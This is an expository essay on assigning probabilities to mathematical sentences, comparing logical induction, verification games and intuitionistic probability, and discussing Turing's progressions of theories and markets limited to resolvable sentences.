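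No program can win this game as Verifier, because a program that did could be used to solve the halting problem. Given any program p, let f(n) be 1 if p is still running after n steps and 0 if it has halted by then. To win, Verifier must reply with a finite set of numbers that includes one where f is lowest. We could then compute f at each of those numbers. If any value is 0, p halts, and if every value is 1, p never halts.

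No program wins as Falsifier either. A Falsifier program has to open with a particular finite set of functions, and a Verifier program that happens to have their lowest points stored in a table will beat it. So the sentence is neither constructively true nor constructively false, and the theorem, even if it held in full, would imply nothing about its price. Pallavi Sudhir writes that he doesn't know what happens to the prices of such sentences, and that these prices may depend on the order in which traders enter the market.

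PA proves this sentence by a short induction, so a logical inductor over PA prices it at $1 in the limit. The proof shows that a lowest value exists but gives no way to find it, so the proof is worth nothing in the game. *Betting on what is un-falsifiable and un-verifiable* embraces this consequence. It interprets the probability of "some x passes with every y" as the probability that traders will construct an x that survives every y they construct. This is close to *constructivism* in the philosophy of mathematics, the view that proving something exists requires showing how to construct it.

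It also makes the price depend on effort. If finding a good x takes a month of computing while finding a good y takes a second, traders will pay less for the Verifier's side. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh suggest a separate market in which traders buy players, so that the cost of a player could be added back to the price to estimate a probability. They also have practical questions in mind. A claim about the long-run frequency of an experimental result, for example, is a Π3 sentence about the individual results.

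### Letting the two prices add up to less than $1

In the game market, as in the limit of a logical inductor, the prices of φ and ¬φ add up to $1. *From Classical to Intuitionistic Probability* (Weatherson, 2003) argues that they needn't. The argument starts from the philosopher Gilbert Harman's observation that a bet on a true sentence pays only if someone discovers that the sentence is true.

Weatherson's example is whether O. J. Simpson was guilty of murder. A criminal jury acquitted him, and a civil jury found him liable. Suppose a bettor thinks there is a 30% chance that conclusive proof of guilt will emerge, a 20% chance that conclusive proof of innocence will, and a 50% chance that neither ever will. This bettor can sensibly pay up to 30 cents for a bet on guilt with a $1 prize, and up to 20 cents for the same bet on innocence. Delay alone doesn't explain why the two prices total only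 50 cents, because in Weatherson's version the prize earns interest from the day of the bet.

Such prices guarantee the bettor a loss only if one of the two bets must pay, which is the point in dispute. The usual objection assumes that one must, so that anyone who bought both from the bettor for a total of 50 cents would be certain to collect a dollar.

To turn this into a theory, Weatherson keeps the laws of probability and changes the logic underneath them. The laws are:

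- A contradiction has probability 0, and a logical truth has probability 1.
- If A implies B, then Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B).
- Pr(A) + Pr(B) = Pr(A or B) + Pr(A and B).

Classical logic counts "A or not A" as a logical truth, and these laws then give the ordinary probability calculus. *Intuitionistic logic*, which constructive mathematicians use, does not, because it lets one assert "A or B" only when one can assert A or can assert B. If B is "not A", then "A and B" is a contradiction and the last law becomes

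Pr(A) + Pr(not A) = Pr(A or not A).

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.5.

Weatherson also has a betting argument for these laws. In it, knowledge can grow along branching paths but may stop growing at any point. A bet on A pays once A becomes known, and a bet on "A or B" pays only once A or B does. The pair of bets on A and on B therefore always pays the same as the pair on "A or B" and on "A and B", so a sensible bettor should value the two pairs equally. Weatherson proves that someone avoids all inconsistencies of this kind if and only if their degrees of belief obey the intuitionistic laws. The proof assumes that the value of a list of bets is the sum of the values of the individual bets, which Weatherson calls unrealistic.

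Other logicians have adopted these laws, although *Probabilistic Epistemic Updates on Algebras* (2016) notes that there is still no consensus on what an intuitionistic probability should be. Prices also depend on the terms of the bet. Dietz (2010), in *On Generalizing Kolmogorov*, shows this for a different logic, in which some sentences are neither true nor false. If the bookmaker cancels bets on such sentences, prices measure the probability that a sentence is true given that it is either true or false. If the bookmaker refunded bets on questions that stay open, the bettor above would pay 60 cents and 40 cents, which again add up to $1. But the bookmaker would never know when to give the refunds.

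Holm (2009), in *Constructive Perspectives on Inductive Logic*, raises a related difficulty for Harman, who wanted to give a positive probability to the possibility that a question is never settled. If probabilities apply only to what someone could discover, this possibility can't have one, because in general nobody can discover in a finite time that an answer will never come. Weatherson's laws also rule out a positive probability, since "neither A nor not A" is a contradiction in intuitionistic logic and so has probability 0. The missing 50 cents therefore doesn't belong to any sentence. Holm thinks the rest of Harman's argument survives, because it requires only that an answer isn't guaranteed.

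### Three prices for an unsettled sentence

The three approaches agree about the digits of π, where a finite calculation will settle every bet, but disagree about sentences such as "PA is consistent".

| | Plausible worlds (logical induction) | Verification game | Intuitionistic probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A share is worth $1 | in worlds where the sentence is true | when the holder wins the game | when someone learns that the sentence is true |
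| φ and ¬φ together | $1 in the limit | $1 | $1 or less |
| "PA is consistent", if only PA's proofs count as knowledge | strictly between $0 and $1 in the limit | $1, if opponents can't pass forever | as low as $0, and the same for its negation |
| "Every f on the list takes a lowest value" | $1 in the limit | no guarantee | may stay below $1, as the proof is not constructive |

(The game ignores PA's proofs, so the condition in the third row makes no difference to it.)

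Using plausible worlds gives every sentence a price that is consistent with the other prices in the limit, but a share in an undecidable sentence never pays out. The defence of using these worlds is that, if the theory is sound, the actual truth values always form one of them.

The game restores real payments, but it makes the price depend on what programs can find and loses the ordinary connection between a general claim and its instances. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh point out that the limiting price of "some x passes" can't always equal the limit of the prices of "some x up to n passes", since that would bring back the payments their lemma rules out. They defend the game by arguing that a trader can draw on the whole market's ingenuity, so the price of a sentence that is hard for any one player to win need not stay low. This defence is reasonable for someone who needs the x in order to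 use it, but less persuasive for the sentence about lowest values, which hardly anyone who understands it doubts.

Intuitionistic probability describes most accurately what a bettor should pay if only discoveries count. But a price of 5 cents can mean that a sentence is probably false, or that it is probably true and nobody will ever find out. Holm considers this drawback drastic for science, because no finite number of observations can verify a claim about an endless series of them, such as that all ravens are black. If probability means the probability of verification, the claim gets 0 however many black ravens are observed. Holm instead looks for a standard closer to never being refuted, and the share in "no asteroid will ever hit the Earth" also works this way.

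Weatherson mainly addresses people who already tie belief to evidence or to betting, and argues that by their own standards they should prefer the intuitionistic laws to giving up additivity. That case may be hardest to make in mathematics. Borja Macías, Coniglio and Hernández-Tello (2026), in *Paraconsistent and paracomplete probabilities*, accept that someone with little evidence either way may reasonably give low probabilities to both a sentence and its negation. But they treat a mathematical conjecture as the standard example of a different situation, in which one knows that the sentence is either true or false, and not both, but doesn't know which. Their logic marks such sentences with a special symbol. Once a reasoner is certain that the mark applies, "φ or not φ" has probability 1, and the probabilities of φ and ¬φ again add up to 1.

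## What does it cost to let decidability stand in for truth?

Verification games and intuitionistic probabilities each lack something that most people want from a probability, which makes proof look better as a standard. But a reasoner scored by proofs inherits any mistakes in the theory that supplies them, and it gets no feedback on sentences the theory neither proves nor disproves.

### Whose proofs?

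Suppose four people build logical inductors from the same design but feed them theorems from different theories. If ZFC proves nothing false about arithmetic, the limiting probabilities come out as follows:

| Theory | "The 10^100th digit of π is a 7" | "PA is consistent" | "ZFC is consistent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| PA | 0 or 1, correctly | strictly between 0 and 1 | strictly between 0 and 1 |
| PA plus "PA is consistent" | the same | 1 | strictly between 0 and 1 |
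| ZFC | the same | 1 | strictly between 0 and 1 |
| PA plus "PA is inconsistent" | the same | 0 | 0 |

The last inductor assigns probability 1 to two false sentences, but its theory is consistent and no efficient trader can exploit its prices, so it meets the logical induction criterion just as the others do.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh object that the framework never explains why anyone should give credence to a particular formal theory. Ideally, they write, the explanation would be that good theories make a lot of money on the market. They expect the lack of an explanation to matter to people who design artificial agents with beliefs about mathematics, since such an agent should be able to reflect beyond the limits of one theory.

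Basing a theory's credence on its performance is harder than it sounds. Every consistent theory that contains PA gives the same correct answers to finite calculations, so bets on digits of π could never count against the theory in the last row. A verification game could, because someone who buys "PA is inconsistent" has to name a proof of 0 = 1 to win. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh suggest measuring a theory's strength by the most money a trader could make while trading and playing only according to the theory. They point out that in a version of the game where one player may take back moves, a formal proof amounts to a program for playing. They don't develop the idea further.

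A more practical reply is that nobody would choose the theory in the last row, and the theories people do choose agree about arithmetic. *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (Walsh, 2021) surveys the evidence. Logicians compare two theories by asking whether the consistency of one implies the consistency of the other. The theories that arise in practice, from weak fragments of arithmetic to strong extensions of set theory, all seem to fall into a single line under this comparison, although logicians can use self-reference and similar tricks to construct pairs that are not comparable. Some extensions of ZFC contradict each other about infinite sets, but Walsh quotes the set theorist John Steel as saying that "there is no divergence at the arithmetic level". The stronger theory proves everything about the whole numbers that the weaker one does, and more.

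The philosopher Penelope Maddy has proposed choosing axioms that make a theory as strong as possible. In general this advice could be contradictory, because for some sentences, adding either the sentence or its negation makes ZFC stronger. Walsh notes that no such sentence is known among the natural candidates for new axioms.

This reply is good enough for someone choosing between PA and ZFC today. It is weaker as a philosophical answer, since nobody has defined "natural", and Walsh allows that the pattern might be an illusion caused by too few examples. Theories can also agree and all be wrong. Mathematicians also rely on evidence that no single theory's proofs contain, such as worked examples and the hunches of experienced mathematicians.

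### Can one keep adding axioms?

A reasoner does not have to stay with the theory it started from. Anyone who accepts PA has good reason to accept that PA is consistent, and can add that as an axiom. The larger theory cannot prove its own consistency, but the reasoner can add that too. In 1939 Alan Turing studied what happens if one never stops:

- T₀ is PA.
- T₁ is T₀ plus "T₀ is consistent", T₂ is T₁ plus "T₁ is consistent", and so on.
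- T_ω contains the axioms of all of these theories. (ω is the first infinite ordinal, the position that comes after 0, 1, 2 and all the other whole numbers.)
- T_(ω+1) is T_ω plus "T_ω is consistent".

Turing proved that every true Π1 sentence is provable in some version of T_(ω+1). If ZFC is consistent, for example, some version of T_(ω+1) proves that it is. This seems to fully resolve the worry about unsettled Π1 sentences.

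The catch is in the word "version". To write "T_ω is consistent" as a sentence of arithmetic, one has to refer to a program that lists the axioms of T_ω. Many different programs print that same list, and PA can't always prove that they do. So the choice of program affects what the new axiom implies. Let φ be the true sentence "every number passes the check". One can choose the program like this:

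1. At stage n, the program checks whether n passes. If it does, the program prints the axioms of T_n. If it doesn't, the program adds the axiom "the theory this program lists is consistent". (Gödel's device for self-reference lets a program refer to itself.)
2. Because φ is true, every number passes, and the program lists exactly the axioms of T_ω.
3. If φ were false, the listed theory would assert its own consistency, so by the second incompleteness theorem it would be inconsistent. PA can prove this conditional statement.
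4. T_(ω+1) has the axiom that the listed theory is consistent. Together with step 3, this proves φ.

Walsh points out that the proof does not need the earlier consistency axioms and depends entirely on how the theory is described. Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024), in *Feferman's completeness theorem*, explain that we recognise such a description as the theory we meant only if we already know φ. The same construction also works when φ is false, but it then produces an inconsistent theory, which proves φ along with everything else. Until a counterexample turns up, someone reading the two programs cannot tell which one is safe.

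Turing saw this and called the theorem "of no value". He wrote that one could use it to "prove" Fermat's last theorem, but only by assuming Fermat's theorem is true when choosing the description.

With the straightforward program, which prints the axioms in order, T_(ω+1) is much weaker. ZFC proves that everything T_(ω+1) proves is true of the whole numbers. So if T_(ω+1) proved that ZFC is consistent, then ZFC would too, which is impossible if ZFC is consistent.

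No single way of continuing the sequence captures every true Π1 sentence either. Pakhomov and colleagues observe that if one did, the result would be a consistent theory with a listable set of axioms that proves all of these sentences. An algorithm could then decide whether any program p halts by running p while looking for a proof that p never halts, but the halting problem is unsolvable.

In 1962, Solomon Feferman extended Turing's result using stronger axioms, which state that whenever the previous theory proves that a number has some property, the number has it. With these axioms, every true sentence of arithmetic has a proof at some stage of some sequence of theories. Pakhomov and colleagues calculate that a sequence of length ω + 1 is enough for any true Π3 sentence, and one of length ω² + 1 for any true Π5 sentence. Feferman also showed that a single, much longer sequence can prove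 every arithmetical truth. Walsh notes that picking out such a sequence is harder than picking out the truths themselves.

According to *Automatic structures and the problem of natural well-orderings* (2024), Turing suggested a partial solution in which only certain carefully selected descriptions of the stages are allowed. This blocks the trick, and Pakhomov and colleagues say that the number of stages a theory needs then reflects its strength. But this selection again requires a notion of "natural" that nobody has defined, and any single computable sequence still leaves some true Π1 sentences unsettled.

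A reasoner can strengthen its theory honestly and gain something each time. Moving from T₀ to T₁, for instance, settles the consistency of PA. But Turing's theorem doesn't justify expecting that strengthening will eventually settle whatever the reasoner wants to know, since a sequence that settles a particular hard sentence may do so only because someone wrote the answer into it.

### No track record

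Suppose an inductor over PA assigns 80% probability both to a claim about a remote digit of π and to the claim that program p never halts. The calibration theorems apply to the first claim because it belongs to a sequence in which PA decides every claim. They don't cover the second if PA can't decide it. In that case, no proof in PA will show whether 80% was sensible, and another inductor could have converged to 20%.

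The reasoner can't put all such sentences aside, though that would help, because no program can sort sentences into those PA decides and those it doesn't. The uncertainty therefore also affects sentences that do have proofs.

One response is to separate two kinds of doubt. Under *logical uncertainty* in a narrow sense, the reasoner knows a procedure that would give the answer but lacks the time or computing power to run it. Examples are whether a given huge number is the product of exactly two primes and what the first digit is of Graham's number, an enormous whole number. Under *mathematical uncertainty*, the reasoner knows no procedure that is sure to give an answer. Fermat's last theorem was in this position until Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s, although it was provable all along. The distinction therefore depends on what the reasoner knows as well as on the sentence.

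On this view, ordinary probability theory fails mainly for logical uncertainty, since a probability distribution over completions of PA can express doubt about an independent sentence. One could even update the distribution on physical experiments or the opinions of mathematicians. A mathematician who checks a conjecture for the first million numbers and finds no exception usually becomes more confident in it. But checking examples doesn't change the distribution, because it gave each of those million cases probability 1 from the start.

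Σ1 sentences are an edge case. If "program p halts" is true, PA proves it, so doubt about its truth is the same as doubt about whether a proof exists, which resembles logical uncertainty. But if the sentence is false, PA may never refute it, and someone waiting for the answer could wait forever. For practical purposes, it is better to group these sentences with mathematical uncertainty and reserve "logical uncertainty" for sentences the reasoner knows it could resolve. "Program p halts within a billion steps" qualifies because running p for that many steps will answer it.

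### A market for resolvable sentences only

If the guarantees cover only settled sentences, one could stop assigning probabilities to the others. This would take only a small change to a logical inductor, which would keep the market in a sentence closed until the deductive process proves that the sentence is resolvable, for example by proving that a certain program halts and that its output gives the answer. "PA is consistent" would have no price in a market over PA. A claim about the output of a slow program would get a price as soon as the deductive process proved that the program halts.

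The filter needs a theory that proves no false Σ1 sentence. PA plus "PA is inconsistent" proves its own inconsistency, and therefore proves that it settles every sentence. A market based on that theory would open for every sentence, including those the theory never settles. Because of this requirement, the proposal reduces the second cost but doesn't remove the first.

Closing some markets does not by itself improve the remaining prices. The proposal appeals mainly because of the hope that a reasoner with a narrower task could learn at a useful speed. The theorems about logical inductors hold in the limit, with no general estimate of how long convergence takes. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a survey of research directions, lists as a gap to fill the lack of effective estimates of how much computation a logical inductor needs for various tasks.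 *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, still presents logical induction as an answer to logical uncertainty.

For logical inductors in general, nobody can fill the gap completely. Suppose, as Garrabrant and colleagues do in their proof, that a program f could compute, for every theorem and every margin, a day after which the theorem's price stays within that margin of $1. Given any sentence φ, we could run two searches side by side:

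- The first looks for a proof of φ.
- The second looks for a whole number b and a day later than f(φ, 1/b) on which the price of φ is no higher than 1 − 1/b.

If φ is a theorem, only the first search succeeds. If φ is not a theorem, non-dogmatism keeps its limiting price below $1, so the second search succeeds. Running both searches would therefore determine whether any sentence is a theorem, which no program can do.

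This argument doesn't work for a market in resolvable sentences. A program can determine which of those are theorems by waiting for the answer, so a computable f for them creates no contradiction, and the hope is consistent with the impossibility result. But waiting until the answer arrives is itself a computable bound, and it is useless because the prices are meant to guide people before then.

### How fast could it learn?

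An earlier paper, *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016), suggests that long delays are nearly as bad as endless ones. It studies how to predict large computations from the results of smaller ones. Its algorithm, EvOp, chooses between forecasters by their records, and the delays make those records misleading. In one example, forecasters have to predict the same coin flip 1,000 times before they see it, then the next flip 10,000 times, and so on. A forecaster who always predicts heads with certainty does worse on average than one who correctly says 50%, but has the better total score about half of the time, because the latest flip outweighs all the earlier ones.

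EvOp deals with this by counting only some of the predictions, waiting for the answer to each one before counting another. If some forecaster on its list is optimal, EvOp's predictions eventually match that forecaster's. The paper also bounds how long this takes when the list is finite, the forecasters keep disagreeing, and the delays stay below a known function. The bound is calculated by applying that function repeatedly to its own output, with more repetitions for a smaller chance of failure.

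Suppose the answer to day n's question arrives on day 2^n and the forecasters disagree every day. Starting from day 1, the repetitions lead to days 2, 4, 16 and 65,536, and then to a day whose number has 19,729 digits. The researchers write, "To call these bounds 'weak' is an understatement." They have no bound for arbitrary programs, because some never produce an answer.

A market in resolvable sentences avoids only this last problem. Its delays are finite, so a bound like EvOp's can exist, but a proof that a program halts may give no useful information about when it halts.

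The situation is better if the answers arrive promptly. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) considers an agent that makes a decision in every round and immediately receives a reward between 0 and 1. For example, it might choose between a sure reward of 0.6 and a reward equal to some remote binary digit of π. The agent has a list of hypotheses, which are programs that output a recommended choice and a promised reward. In the limit, the agent must not overestimate its rewards on average. If a hypothesis's promised rewards keep exceeding what the agent expects to get, the agent must keep testing that hypothesis until its record shows that the promises are too high.

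Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent by holding an auction in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its money if it has less than that. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and collects the reward. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance each round, so that none is shut out permanently. The agent needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses.

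Oesterheld and colleagues state their guarantees only for the limit. They add that no theory could tell people in practice what odds to offer on a particular conjecture. An agent that satisfies their criterion learns to treat unpredictable binary digits as 50-50, but it need not do so at first.

Still, their construction gives some finite bounds. The agent's total overestimate never exceeds the total allowance distributed so far. In their example, hypothesis number i receives 1/(n·i²) in round n. At that rate, the tenth hypothesis would need about 10^43 rounds to accumulate the full dollar that guarantees it can back any promise. But their conditions also permit an allowance of 1/(√n·i²), which reduces the wait to about 2,600 rounds. If this hypothesis always delivers at least what it promises, then over a million rounds the agent's average reward falls short of the average promise by less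 than one cent.

This rate is usable, at least for a short list of hypotheses. On a list of all programs, a 100-bit program might be number 2^100 and need about 10^120 rounds to save its dollar. It therefore seems reasonable to hope for useful convergence when answers come quickly and there are only a few heuristics, but neither condition is guaranteed by knowing that every question is resolvable.

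### Does anything practical depend on the other sentences?

The proposal would be easier to accept if the sentences it excludes had no practical use. The argument that they have none starts from physics. As far as anyone can tell, a computer with enough time could simulate any physical process. If so, whenever people are unsure what will happen by some date because they lack mathematical knowledge, a finite computation would give them the answer, and they are unsure only because they can't run it.

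Cryptography is a good test because its users depend on unproved mathematics. An eavesdropper can in principle read an encrypted message by trying every key, so the content of the message is a matter of logical uncertainty. To judge whether its system is secure, a bank needs to know only whether some program of at most a certain length can break keys of the size it uses within the time an attacker has. Trying all such programs would answer this, but would take far too much computation to be practical. Cryptographers usually ask a more general question, whether an efficient attack exists for keys of every size, and the standard axioms might not settle that.

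The same replacement works for many other general questions. An engineer who asks whether a controller will ever fail can instead ask whether it will fail in the next thousand years. *Math for AI safety* discusses programs such as FairBot, which search for a proof of some statement and act on whether they find one. If the search has a limited budget, the result depends only on whether a proof exists within that budget, which is also a finite question.

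Bounded rationality is the study of decisions made with limited computing power. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh note that the decision problems and games in this field depend only on mathematical questions that have an answer by a fixed time, because the players have to be paid.

Mercier and colleagues would not accept the restriction. They mention a similar one, in which a program assigns probabilities only to sentences whose quantifiers range only up to some fixed number, and reject it as draconian. They want a logic that can express scientific hypotheses, many of which are completely general. The disagreement is partly about what probabilities are for. Deciding whether to cross a bridge requires only a prediction about the bridge, but a theory that assigns no probability to a law of nature can't help someone who wants to know how strongly the evidence supports that law.

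The argument from physics is strong for decisions with a deadline. It is less convincing for people who care about an unlimited future, since no claim about a finite period means quite the same thing as "this will never happen". It also depends on the laws of physics being computable, which is plausible but unproved.

### Do general theorems earn their keep?

Another objection is that general statements help to answer finite questions, even if only finite questions matter in the end. For example, n objects can be put in order in n! ways, where n! is 1 × 2 × … × n. To find the first digit of the number of orderings of 100 objects, a program that counted a billion orderings per second would need more than 10^141 years. A program that used the formula would multiply the numbers from 1 to 100 and find the answer, 9, almost instantly. A reasoner with no opinion about general statements would do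 worse than one that knew the formula.

Each case of the formula, however, is a resolvable sentence. A program could check "100 objects have 100! orderings" by counting, so the restricted market can price it, and the reasoner can use it as a shortcut once the price is high enough. A logical inductor learns to give such cases high prices long before anyone could check them. The market can also price the general formula, because PA proves it and a proof of a sentence shows that the sentence is resolvable.

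This leaves only general statements that nobody has proved or shown to be resolvable. People use these in calculations. In 1976 Gary Miller published a fast test for prime numbers that is certain to be right if a generalisation of the Riemann hypothesis holds. Anyone deciding how far to trust the test could ask how probable the hypothesis was, or how probable it was that the test gave the right answer for all numbers of up to 1,000 digits. The second question concerns only finitely many numbers, including every number they were likely to meet.

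The objector can answer that the best way to judge the finite claim is to think about the general one, and that seems right. Mathematicians would not assess Miller's test by its record alone when they had other evidence about the hypothesis behind it. But this shows only that a good reasoner thinks about general statements, and a market can reward that thinking without pricing the statements themselves. A trader may privately estimate how likely the hypothesis is and use the estimate to bet on finite claims. If the estimates are good, the trader gets richer and gains more influence over prices.

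The restricted market doesn't help someone writing that trader's program work out how to reason about the hypothesis. Its defenders can fairly reply that the trader's opinion need not be a probability, since no bet on the hypothesis has a guaranteed payout, but this doesn't explain how the trader should reason about it.
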